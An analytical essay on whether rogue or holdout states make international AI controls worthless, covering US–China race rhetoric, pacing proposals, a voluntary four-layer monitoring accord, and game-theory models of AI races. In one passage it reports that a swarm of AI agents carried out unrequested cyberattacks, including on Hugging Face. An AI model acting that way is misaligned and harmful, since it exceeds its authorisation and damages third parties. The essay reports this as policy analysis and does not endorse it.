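# The futility argument against international AI regulation: do rogue actors make agreed controls worthless?

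## What does the futility argument claim?

The futility argument against international AI regulation is the claim that limits on AI achieve nothing because some actors will ignore them. These limits mostly concern frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run them). Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of Canada's House of Commons, put the argument to two witnesses at a committee hearing in December 2025. He described a scenario in which Canada restricts development at home and signs treaties with many other countries, but Russia or China stays out. Canada's adversaries would then continue an arms race while Canadians "just watch and hope that things don't get out of hand" (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, 2025). He also worried that a country that holds back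 may not have the tools to defend itself against whatever the others build.

The witnesses, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety firm Conjecture, had asked Canada to negotiate a ban on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has made one of the milder proposals. He wants pacing, which means slowing the improvement of frontier AI without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Both camps fear loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Both also depend on verification, which means checking that other parties keep an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) would start by giving outside evaluators employee-like access to each frontier company. He puts coordination with authoritarian governments last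 and warns that compliance is hard to verify.

### Three versions of the argument

People who make the futility argument tend to shift between three claims. The first is that a country or company gains nothing from unilateral restraint, because its rivals continue. Gabriel Hardy, another Conservative at the same hearing, raised this concern when he asked whether Canada would simply fall behind if it slowed down and others didn't. The second, the cheating version, is that some rivals will sign an agreement to limit AI development together and then break it. The third, the holdout version, is that states that never join will undermine the agreement. Barrett's question was about this third claim.

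McBride and Thierer (2025), two policy researchers who oppose binding AI treaties, make all three claims within a few lines of each other in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, one of the fullest statements of the case. They write that nations under threat "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments", that safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations, and that other countries will catch up or race ahead if the United States accepts new limits.

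Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others, though. McBride and Thierer point out that China declined to sign a nonbinding blueprint on military AI. That is evidence of holding out, not cheating. If anything, a government that won't sign even a nonbinding text seems to attach some weight to its signature. McBride and Thierer also quote the columnist Tyler Cowen, who says China and Russia have no plans to stop developing AI. That bears on unilateral restraint, since it concerns what rivals intend to do when offered nothing in return. It doesn't establish what they would do if the United States bound itself too. Likewise, a record of broken treaties would support the claim about cheating but wouldn't establish how much damage a non-member could do.

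One can also consistently accept one version and reject the others. Alfour told the committee that countries should not act unilaterally against their own interests, "much less on blind trust", and that no country should bear the economic cost of restrictions while others forge ahead. Alfour concluded that an international agreement is needed for things like data centres, which are useful in themselves but also necessary for building superintelligence. Employees of the leading AI companies reasoned similarly in "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement that gathered more than 1,200 signatures, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The text, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense competitive pressure on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally. Axios'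 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) likened this position to a prisoner's dilemma. Because they saw unilateral restraint as weak, the signatories wanted to prepare for restraint by everyone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

### The premises

Written out step by step, the argument looks like this:

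1. A rival will continue to develop frontier AI, whatever limits others accept.
2. The rival's progress cancels the benefit of the others' restraint.
3. If the rival has signed an agreement and cheats, the other parties cannot detect the cheating in time.
4. Even if they detect it, they cannot answer it, whether by stopping the rival or by making up for its gain.
5. Therefore the controls are worthless.

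The unilateral version assumes only that a rival will continue and that its progress cancels the benefit of restraint. Nobody has made a promise, so there is no cheating to detect. The holdout version also assumes that the members of an agreement cannot counter a state outside it. Detection matters less here because a government that refuses to join usually does so openly, although it may hide its progress.

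The cheating version uses every premise on the list, but its defenders need to show only that the other parties would fail to detect cheating or that they could not respond effectively. Detection and response are each useless without the other, so someone who defends an agreement has to show both that the parties would notice and that they would still have time to act. However, the premise that a rival will continue is partly a prediction about incentives. A government that expects the others to catch it and respond has less reason to cheat, so any doubt about premises 3 and 4 also weakens premise 1.

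McBride and Thierer's strongest argument is about detection. Nuclear weapons require components that are scarce, expensive or hard to move, which gives inspectors something to look for. Checking an AI agreement might require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, and they think it highly unlikely that competitors would grant it. Leahy, who wants a ban, conceded much of this at the hearing, noting that uranium ore is bulky and centrifuges are conspicuous and hard to build. Data centres share some of these properties, Leahy said, but openly released models do not. Leahy also admitted that export controls on software have not worked very well.

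Whether the premise about cancelled benefits holds depends on what the restraint is for. If the aim is to keep a lead over China, a rival that keeps going does reduce that lead. If the aim is to make companies liable when someone uses their models for fraud at home, foreign progress cancels little of the benefit. If the aim is that nobody builds superintelligence, a single builder anywhere defeats it, but then the premise gives no reason to join the race either. Alfour gave Barrett roughly this last answer, saying that everyone loses whichever country builds superintelligence, because the builder cannot control it. Alfour accepted that, short of that point, there is a real race that benefits those ahead. A defender of the futility argument can fairly reply that nobody knows where that point lies, so a country that stops early may give up large advantages for nothing.

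### Achieving nothing and doing harm

Many critics go further and say that controls do harm because they bind only the honest. The journalist Elliot Leavy (2026) responds to Amodei's essay this way in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. He says America can win the AI race either by supplying the freely downloadable models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and argues that the plan threatens both. Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, as Homeland Security News Wire reported in *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Amodei accepts part of this worry. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he sets the condition that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

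The economist Albert Hirschman classified such objections in a lecture, *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman 1988), which grew into the book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found the same three arguments recurring in two centuries of opposition to civil rights, the vote and the welfare state. The futility thesis is that attempts at change leave the deep structure of things untouched. The perversity thesis is that they produce the opposite of what reformers intended. The jeopardy thesis is that a reform may be feasible and even desirable but endangers some earlier, precious achievement.

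Hirschman remarked that it is difficult to argue futility and perversity at the same time, since a measure can hardly have no effect and also backfire, and that different critics therefore tend to make the two arguments. With AI, the same people often make both. They can do so consistently if they mean different effects. A treaty might do nothing about dangerous AI (futility) but make the United States lose its technological lead (jeopardy). Perversity in the strict sense would mean that the treaty makes AI more dangerous, for example by putting the most reckless developer ahead. McBride and Thierer come close to this argument when they warn that badly made agreements could undermine the peace and security they are meant to advance.

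Each of these claims needs its own support. A critic who shows that a treaty would fail to slow China has shown that it would be futile. To show that it would also be harmful, the critic must show that the honest parties would slow down by enough, and for long enough, for the difference to matter, because a treaty that everybody quietly ignored would be futile but do little harm.

Applying one of Hirschman's labels to an argument does not refute it. In a later article in The American Prospect, Hirschman told reformers to take these arguments seriously because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also repeated a point from the book that even when a policy has perverse effects, some of its benefit often survives. If a rival's progress cancels half of what restraint achieves, the other half remains, so the restraint is not worthless. Sunstein, looking back at the book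 in *The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022), found that evidence sometimes supports the three theses but that people often assert them without any. Hirschman also advised reformers to stop claiming that disaster will follow unless a reform goes through. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence rely on this claim. They would presumably answer that Hirschman had imaginary disasters in mind, but whether this one is imaginary is a large part of the dispute.

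### "If I don't, someone else will"

The futility argument resembles a moral argument that an engineer might use to justify working on a dangerous system, or a government to justify funding one. Jonathan Glover, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses this moral argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975; Polish translation 2003), using the example of a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will take the job otherwise. Glover observes that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since someone else would always do the killing. Yet the argument is hard to rebut for anyone who judges acts mainly by their consequences.

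Glover gave little weight to the usual reply, "What if everyone did that?" A state in a nuclear standoff that asked itself this question without considering how other states would react might conclude that it ought to disarm. If no other state disarmed, it could be annihilated. The example illustrates the unilateral version of the futility argument well.

Glover found a reply based on side effects more promising. Even if someone else takes the job, the total consequences of accepting and refusing may differ. A scientist who refuses can do useful work elsewhere, can campaign against weapons research without looking like a hypocrite, and may slightly lower the standing of such research among colleagues. Sometimes these effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called such cases spirals. For example, when people sell a currency, confidence in it drops, and then more people sell. In *Debunking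 the "I Can't Make Any Difference" Rationale for Inaction*, the Scholars Strategy Network argues similarly that anyone who calls one nation's choice on climate change negligible assumes that other nations will not change what they are doing in response.

How far this helps depends on who is acting. Glover conceded that side effects do not always tip the balance, and that an obscure scientist with a family to feed may have almost no influence on anyone, whereas people would have noticed Bertrand Russell making the same choice. In AI, the United States or a leading company is much closer to Russell's position than Canada is, so its restraint would probably change what others do. A rival might take a pause as an invitation to follow or as a chance to get ahead, and Glover's point does not settle which.

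### The comparison with murder

The law against murder is worth having even though murderers ignore it. It deters some people and lets the state imprison others, and every murder it prevents is a gain even though other murders still happen. If a rule were worthless just because some people ignore it, the entire criminal code would be worthless. The futility argument therefore depends on its premises about cancelled benefits, detection and response.

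But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a murderer is subject to police and courts, while states have no police above them. Advocates of a ban know this. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a substitute, in which a coalition of major powers treats any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its own survival. The coalition would monitor compliance and, if all else failed, use military force. The page cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent. This is a kind of enforcement, but unlike an ordinary arrest, it depends each time on whether the coalition is willing to act.

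The harm also adds up differently, as a distinction from Glover helps to show. During a power shortage, each person who leaves a heater on prolongs the blackout slightly, and the harm grows with the number of heaters. In an election, an extra vote makes no difference unless it tips the result. Murder is like the shortage, so a law that halves the number of murders does a great deal of good. The use of AI for fraud or hacking looks much the same. A superintelligence that its makers cannot control would be like the election, because one violation could be decisive, however many states had complied until then. Compliance could still gain time, and according to the ban proposal, eighty years might well be enough. Such a treaty would succeed or fail by how long it delayed the first violation, which is not how we judge laws against murder.

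## How did the argument come to be about China?

The futility argument doesn't depend on the rival being China, but in the United States the rival has usually been China since 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American reaction. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI to compete. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work people do.) One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

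While Altman wanted money, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, used China to argue against rules. He testified before the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. There he made the unilateral version of the futility argument: if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, its companies would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules.

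In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded instead that the same rivalry was a reason for the government to do more. As Transformer recounts, it recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, made an actual proposal for restraint. Its open letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Schmidt told the Australian Financial Review that he opposed a pause because it would simply benefit China. That June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay against AI safety regulation, in which he called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI".

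There were other objections to the letter besides China. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. That objection would have applied even if China had agreed to join the pause.

Vice President JD Vance returned to the China objection in a May 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He asked whether China would keep developing AI if the United States paused, and worried that Americans would then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Strictly speaking, this objection applies only to unilateral restraint.

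### One premise, opposite policies

Officials under President Biden at first worried about the misuse of advanced AI in general, but their attention then moved to China, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In October 2022, the administration imposed export controls because it feared a Chinese lead, restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

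OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later, and three ideas then became popular among policymakers: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. Someone who believes all three will make large sacrifices to slow China down, because even a small lead could become permanent. Chips were the obvious place to apply pressure, since the United States and its allies dominated their production.

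There was also a more conventional military reason, which holds even if AGI is decades away. Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, gave it in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He argued that Chinese technology companies had stopped resisting the security services once the Alibaba founder Jack Ma disappeared from public view, so it was safe to assume that any commercial technology useful to the Chinese military would reach it.

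The Trump administration kept the premise but reversed much of the policy. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded a Biden rule on AI technology exports two days before it was due to take effect. The department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*.

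The change was mostly in what winning meant. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. If AGI is not near, there is less reason to cut off China's supply of chips and more reason to compete for customers. For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

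The chipmaker Nvidia, which stood to sell those chips, agreed. By December 2025 it had a deal to resume selling China the H20, a limited version of its processor, in return for giving the US government 15% of the revenue, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*. The reversal was only partial, because Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described US policy as facing a choice between striking deals with Beijing and strictly enforcing the controls.

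The claim that China must not win doesn't support any particular policy until someone specifies what winning means and which measures slow China more than they slow the United States. People who use the claim against a safety rule also need to show how long the rule would delay a developer, because a delay of two weeks matters far less than one of two years.

### The campaigns against state laws

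In 2024, opponents used the China argument against a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but in his veto message he mainly objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how risky their use was.

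In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements that year warning of an AI race with China. Its chief executive said a patchwork of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead". Amodei, who also wants the United States to stay ahead of China, criticised the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

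The White House then opposed state rules by other means. In its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), it asked the Federal Communications Commission to evaluate whether those rules interfered with the commission's work. It also ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation.

Transformer found that OpenAI's comments on the plan mention China more than 30 times and invoke it in every policy proposal, including a request to relax copyright restrictions on training data. The copyright argument has some logic, though it may sound opportunistic, because a developer that can ignore copyright has more data to train on. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. It backs candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies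 that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

This is good evidence that companies used the China argument to resist regulation, and that they often attached it to requests that would also have made them money. It is less clear whether the argument persuaded anybody, since Newsom gave another reason for the veto and the vote against the moratorium was almost unanimous.

### The autumn of 2026

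On 8 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an audience in Washington that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". He said nothing else would matter if China pulled away on AI, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* four days later. He argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. His plan begins with the outside evaluators at each frontier company. Next, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps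 don't have to come strictly in that order, and Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei takes the unilateral version of the futility argument seriously. He agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. He expects Chinese projects to run the risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they did so without disaster, he expects they would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In his view, democracies can therefore slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises this passage.

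On this view, a lead gives companies time to be cautious. If American companies were, say, ten months ahead, they could slow down by up to ten months before a Chinese project overtook them. This is why the essay combines a slowdown with measures against China. Amodei wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on smuggling and end unauthorised distillation, in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's outputs. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as saying that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible". There is some tension here, because slowing down for safety shrinks the lead unless the controls slow China by about as much.

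Amodei also writes that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of fearmongering. A plan to seek a government's cooperation while denying it chips was likely to get this reaction, though Beijing might not have cooperated even without the chip controls.

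Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of the reasoning incomplete. A country can lead on benchmarks and trail in manufacturing, energy or robotics, so "a Chinese lead" could mean many things. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating the same systems, in China's hands, as obedient tools of the state. This is partly unfair to Amodei, who says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks too.

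According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. Their support varied in strength. Altman promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out. Nine years after telling officials about a Chinese Manhattan Project, Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government for help with international coordination.

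Trump refused on 14 September. He wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China, and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Zee News' *Trump vs. Silicon Valley* quotes more of his posts, including "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his claim that the United States leads every other country "by a lot". If that claim is right, it supports Amodei's case as much as Trump's, because a country with a large lead has more room to slow down. Trump would need to add that even a large lead could vanish quickly, or that the risks don't justify giving up any of it.

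Bessent's position was more mixed. On 15 September he told Congress that the answer to Chinese competition was more open-source American AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He then spent twelve hours in talks with a Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. They discussed a channel for AI incidents, so that both sides could agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrolled agents and terrorists with biological weapons (Reporter.gr, *Μπέσεντ*). By early October he was criticising AI "alarmism" while conceding that safe development and more US–China cooperation were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*). So the administration that cited China as a reason not to slow down was also negotiating with China about AI risks. These positions are compatible because an incident channel would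 not slow either side down.

### The White House accord and Amodei's second essay

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control, which National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
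- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports.

The accord does not legally bind the companies, sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise them, though Trump called it "morally binding". Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies, examines its wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only when promising to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

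Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the accord largely repeats the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 but goes beyond them because the companies committed to embedding outside experts. That reading looks too generous, because by Martin's account the companies said only that they should do so. The accord also doesn't mention pacing, as the psychologist Gary Marcus noted in Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

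At the end of November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how quickly AI can build its own successors, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

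In this essay, Amodei presents China mainly as the reason not to go further. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He restates his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing.

Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He had made the same accusation in 2025. The accusation is about Anthropic's motives, and it could be true whether or not the rules would help China.

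### The security case against agreements

Most of the speakers so far objected to restraint by the United States alone. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case against mutual restraint in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought "the free world's very survival" was at stake and considered a safety treaty fanciful. He argued that any two governments that feared AI would also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each would be tempted to dash for superintelligence and would fear that the other was about to. Arms control would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy.

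Two governments that would both prefer to keep an agreement could still abandon it out of fear of each other, so this argument doesn't depend on China being unusually dishonest. It does depend on a breakout being fast and its result decisive. If a breakout took two years and the other side could see it coming, the temptation to try would be much weaker. Aschenbrenner proposed an alternative similar to Amodei's, in which democracies would build a large enough lead that they could use some of it to work on safety.

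Michaela Dodge, a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, base their argument on the difference between political systems. They say China wants AI arms control because it is behind in models and hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and because it intends to cheat. They argue that courts enforce treaties in the United States, so "any regulations will be obeyed, more or less", while the Chinese Communist Party knows that "its members will ensure that such regulations are not obeyed in China". They put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can and deny China chips, software, cloud computing and talent.

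If Dodge and Hochberg are right about the difference in enforcement, an agreement would slow only the side that obeys it, at least until that side noticed the cheating and acted. They doubt that it would act, because the other powers knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and lacked the will to respond. Dodge and Hochberg also think that nobody could inspect AI well enough to notice cheating.

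Their evidence that China intends to cheat is thinner. They infer this intent largely from China's conduct under trade agreements, and cite an article on the decline of the American telecoms equipment industry. McBride and Thierer treat China's refusal to sign a text on military AI as a reason to doubt treaties, whereas Dodge and Hochberg treat its eagerness for arms control as one. Both could be right, since a government might avoid one text and welcome another. But if signing and refusing to sign both count as evidence of bad faith, neither can be very strong evidence.

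Dodge and Hochberg cite smuggled Nvidia chips and Chinese use of American cloud services as evidence that an arms control agreement would be impossible to enforce, but their own recommendation to deny China technology depends on stopping both. They could reply that a leaky embargo still slows China somewhat without slowing the United States, whereas a leaky treaty slows the United States and may not slow China at all. That is a fair point about a treaty that limits both sides and has no reliable inspection, but it doesn't apply to one that the United States could leave as soon as it caught China cheating.

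### What the speakers stand to gain

Almost everyone in this dispute has a financial interest in it. Palantir and Scale AI warned of China's military AI and won large Pentagon contracts. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that, according to Transformer, now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to the same article. Those who want restraint have financial interests too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

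The critics of the race story also have ties. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for the journalism centre where the article's author works. Transformer discloses that the foundation also funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's export controls, gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Ben Buchanan, who helped write Biden's 2023 commitments and told Sanger that the government needs to act again, has consulted for Anthropic and other firms. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the middle section of their article, which contains much of the material on chips and enforcement.

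None of this settles whether the futility argument is true, since a premise isn't false just because it suits whoever is speaking. Companies with opposite interests rely on the same premise, that China would overtake a United States that slowed down. Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls, and Nvidia uses it to argue against them.

A speaker's interest does matter when the audience has to take the speaker's word for something. The officials who heard Altman describe a Chinese Manhattan Project in 2017 had good reason to discount it, because he was asking for billions and gave them a claim with no argument to assess. With the warning about SB 1047, by contrast, anyone could estimate what the required tests would cost and compare that with the American lead. Interests also help explain why a claim is so common. When several companies that want lighter regulation repeat the same warning,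 the repetition adds little to the first company's statement.

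## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Aschenbrenner argued that two governments could both want an AI treaty and still abandon it because each feared the other. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is the usual tool for checking such claims about incentives. People who make this argument are usually thinking of a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

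In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here cooperating means developing AI cautiously and defecting means racing. The order in which each player ranks the four possible outcomes defines the game. From best to worst:

1. I race and the other side is cautious.
2. We are both cautious.
3. We both race.
4. I am cautious and the other side races.

A player with this ranking does better by racing, whatever the other side does. If the other side is cautious, racing brings the best outcome instead of the second best. If the other side races, racing brings the third best instead of the worst. So both sides race and get their third choice, although both would have preferred their second.

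A stag hunt swaps the top two outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma, so each player likes joint caution best and racing against a cautious rival second. Being the only cautious player is still the worst outcome. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Joint caution and joint racing are both stable, because each player will be cautious if it expects the other to be, and will race if it expects the other to race.

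*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, illustrates how nuclear weapons can produce either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Suppose that building a bomb costs 1 and that a country with a bomb can take 2 from a country without one. The decision whether to build is then a prisoner's dilemma: building alone yields 1, neither building yields 0, both building yields −1, and being unarmed against an armed rival yields −2. Once both are armed, the decision whether to fire is a stag hunt. The post gives payoffs of 0 if both refrain, −2 for striking a rival that then retaliates, −4 if both strike and −5 for being struck first. Refraining is stable as long as each side trusts the other to refrain.

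A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt call for different treaties. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise alone won't stop either government from racing, even if both sincerely prefer joint caution, so a treaty has to change the payoffs by catching and punishing whoever races. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that is keeping its word, so the treaty mainly has to convince each side that the other is complying. That still requires verification, but not a punishment large enough to outweigh the gain from winning the race.

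### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper for RAND, an American research organisation, presents a simple model that can take the form of either game. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner receives A, and the loser receives a smaller amount, B, because it can still adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the cautious country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If one or both countries race, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers loss of control, misuse of AI to make weapons, and conflict between great powers.

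Each country's expected payoffs are then:

- both cautious: 0.5A + 0.5B
- both race: 0.5A + 0.5B − c
- racing alone: (1 − x)A + xB − c
- cautious alone: xA + (1 − x)B − c

Subtracting the first line from the third shows that a country is tempted to race against a cautious rival if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, the shared cost. Here 0.5 − x is the extra chance of winning that the country gains by racing, and A − B is how much better winning is than losing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if their product is greater than c and a stag hunt if it is smaller.

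Abraham and colleagues leave the quantities as letters, so some invented numbers may help. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. The temptation is then 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, with Country 1's listed first:

| c = 1 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

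Racing alone (6.6) beats joint caution (6), which beats joint racing (5), which beats being cautious alone (3.4). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising the shared cost to 3 changes the order:

| c = 3 | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 is cautious** | 6, 6 | 1.4, 4.6 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4.6, 1.4 | 3, 3 |

Each government now does best under joint caution (6), followed by racing alone (4.6), joint racing (3) and being cautious alone (1.4), which makes the game a stag hunt. The payoffs changed only because both governments expect more damage from a race, not because either has become kinder or more trustworthy.

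Under the same condition, raising the loser's payoff could also change the game. If it rose from 2 to 6, say because the winner had to share the benefits, the temptation would fall to 0.8 and even a shared cost of 1 would give a stag hunt. Letting the loser cheaply copy the winner's work would have a similar effect. However, a promise to share is hard to rely on if the winner becomes powerful enough to ignore it.

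Both countries keep building AI in this model, even when both are cautious, and one of them still gets AGI. The model therefore fits Amodei's pacing better than it fits a ban on superintelligence.

### How likely would disaster have to be?

The August 2026 post models the ban as a game. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If a side builds it, that side loses control of it with probability q, and everybody loses D. Otherwise the builder takes a prize W from the other side.

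A country that builds alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD. This beats the 0 from a joint pause only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, which rearranges to

q < W / (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who had written that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. The formula gives 50% when D equals W, so Ash's figure is right for someone who thinks disaster would be about as bad as victory would be good. Most people would presumably think human extinction is far worse than victory is good. But a commenter objected that W might be enormous too, since a leader who expects superintelligence to cure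 ageing might think that building it quickly would let them live more or less forever. The post's author answered that government leaders probably don't think about AI in those terms, though company chiefs might.

According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. If D is nine times W, 10% is exactly the threshold, so the case for a stag hunt depends on them thinking that disaster is more likely than 10% or that D is more than nine times W. They also run companies rather than governments.

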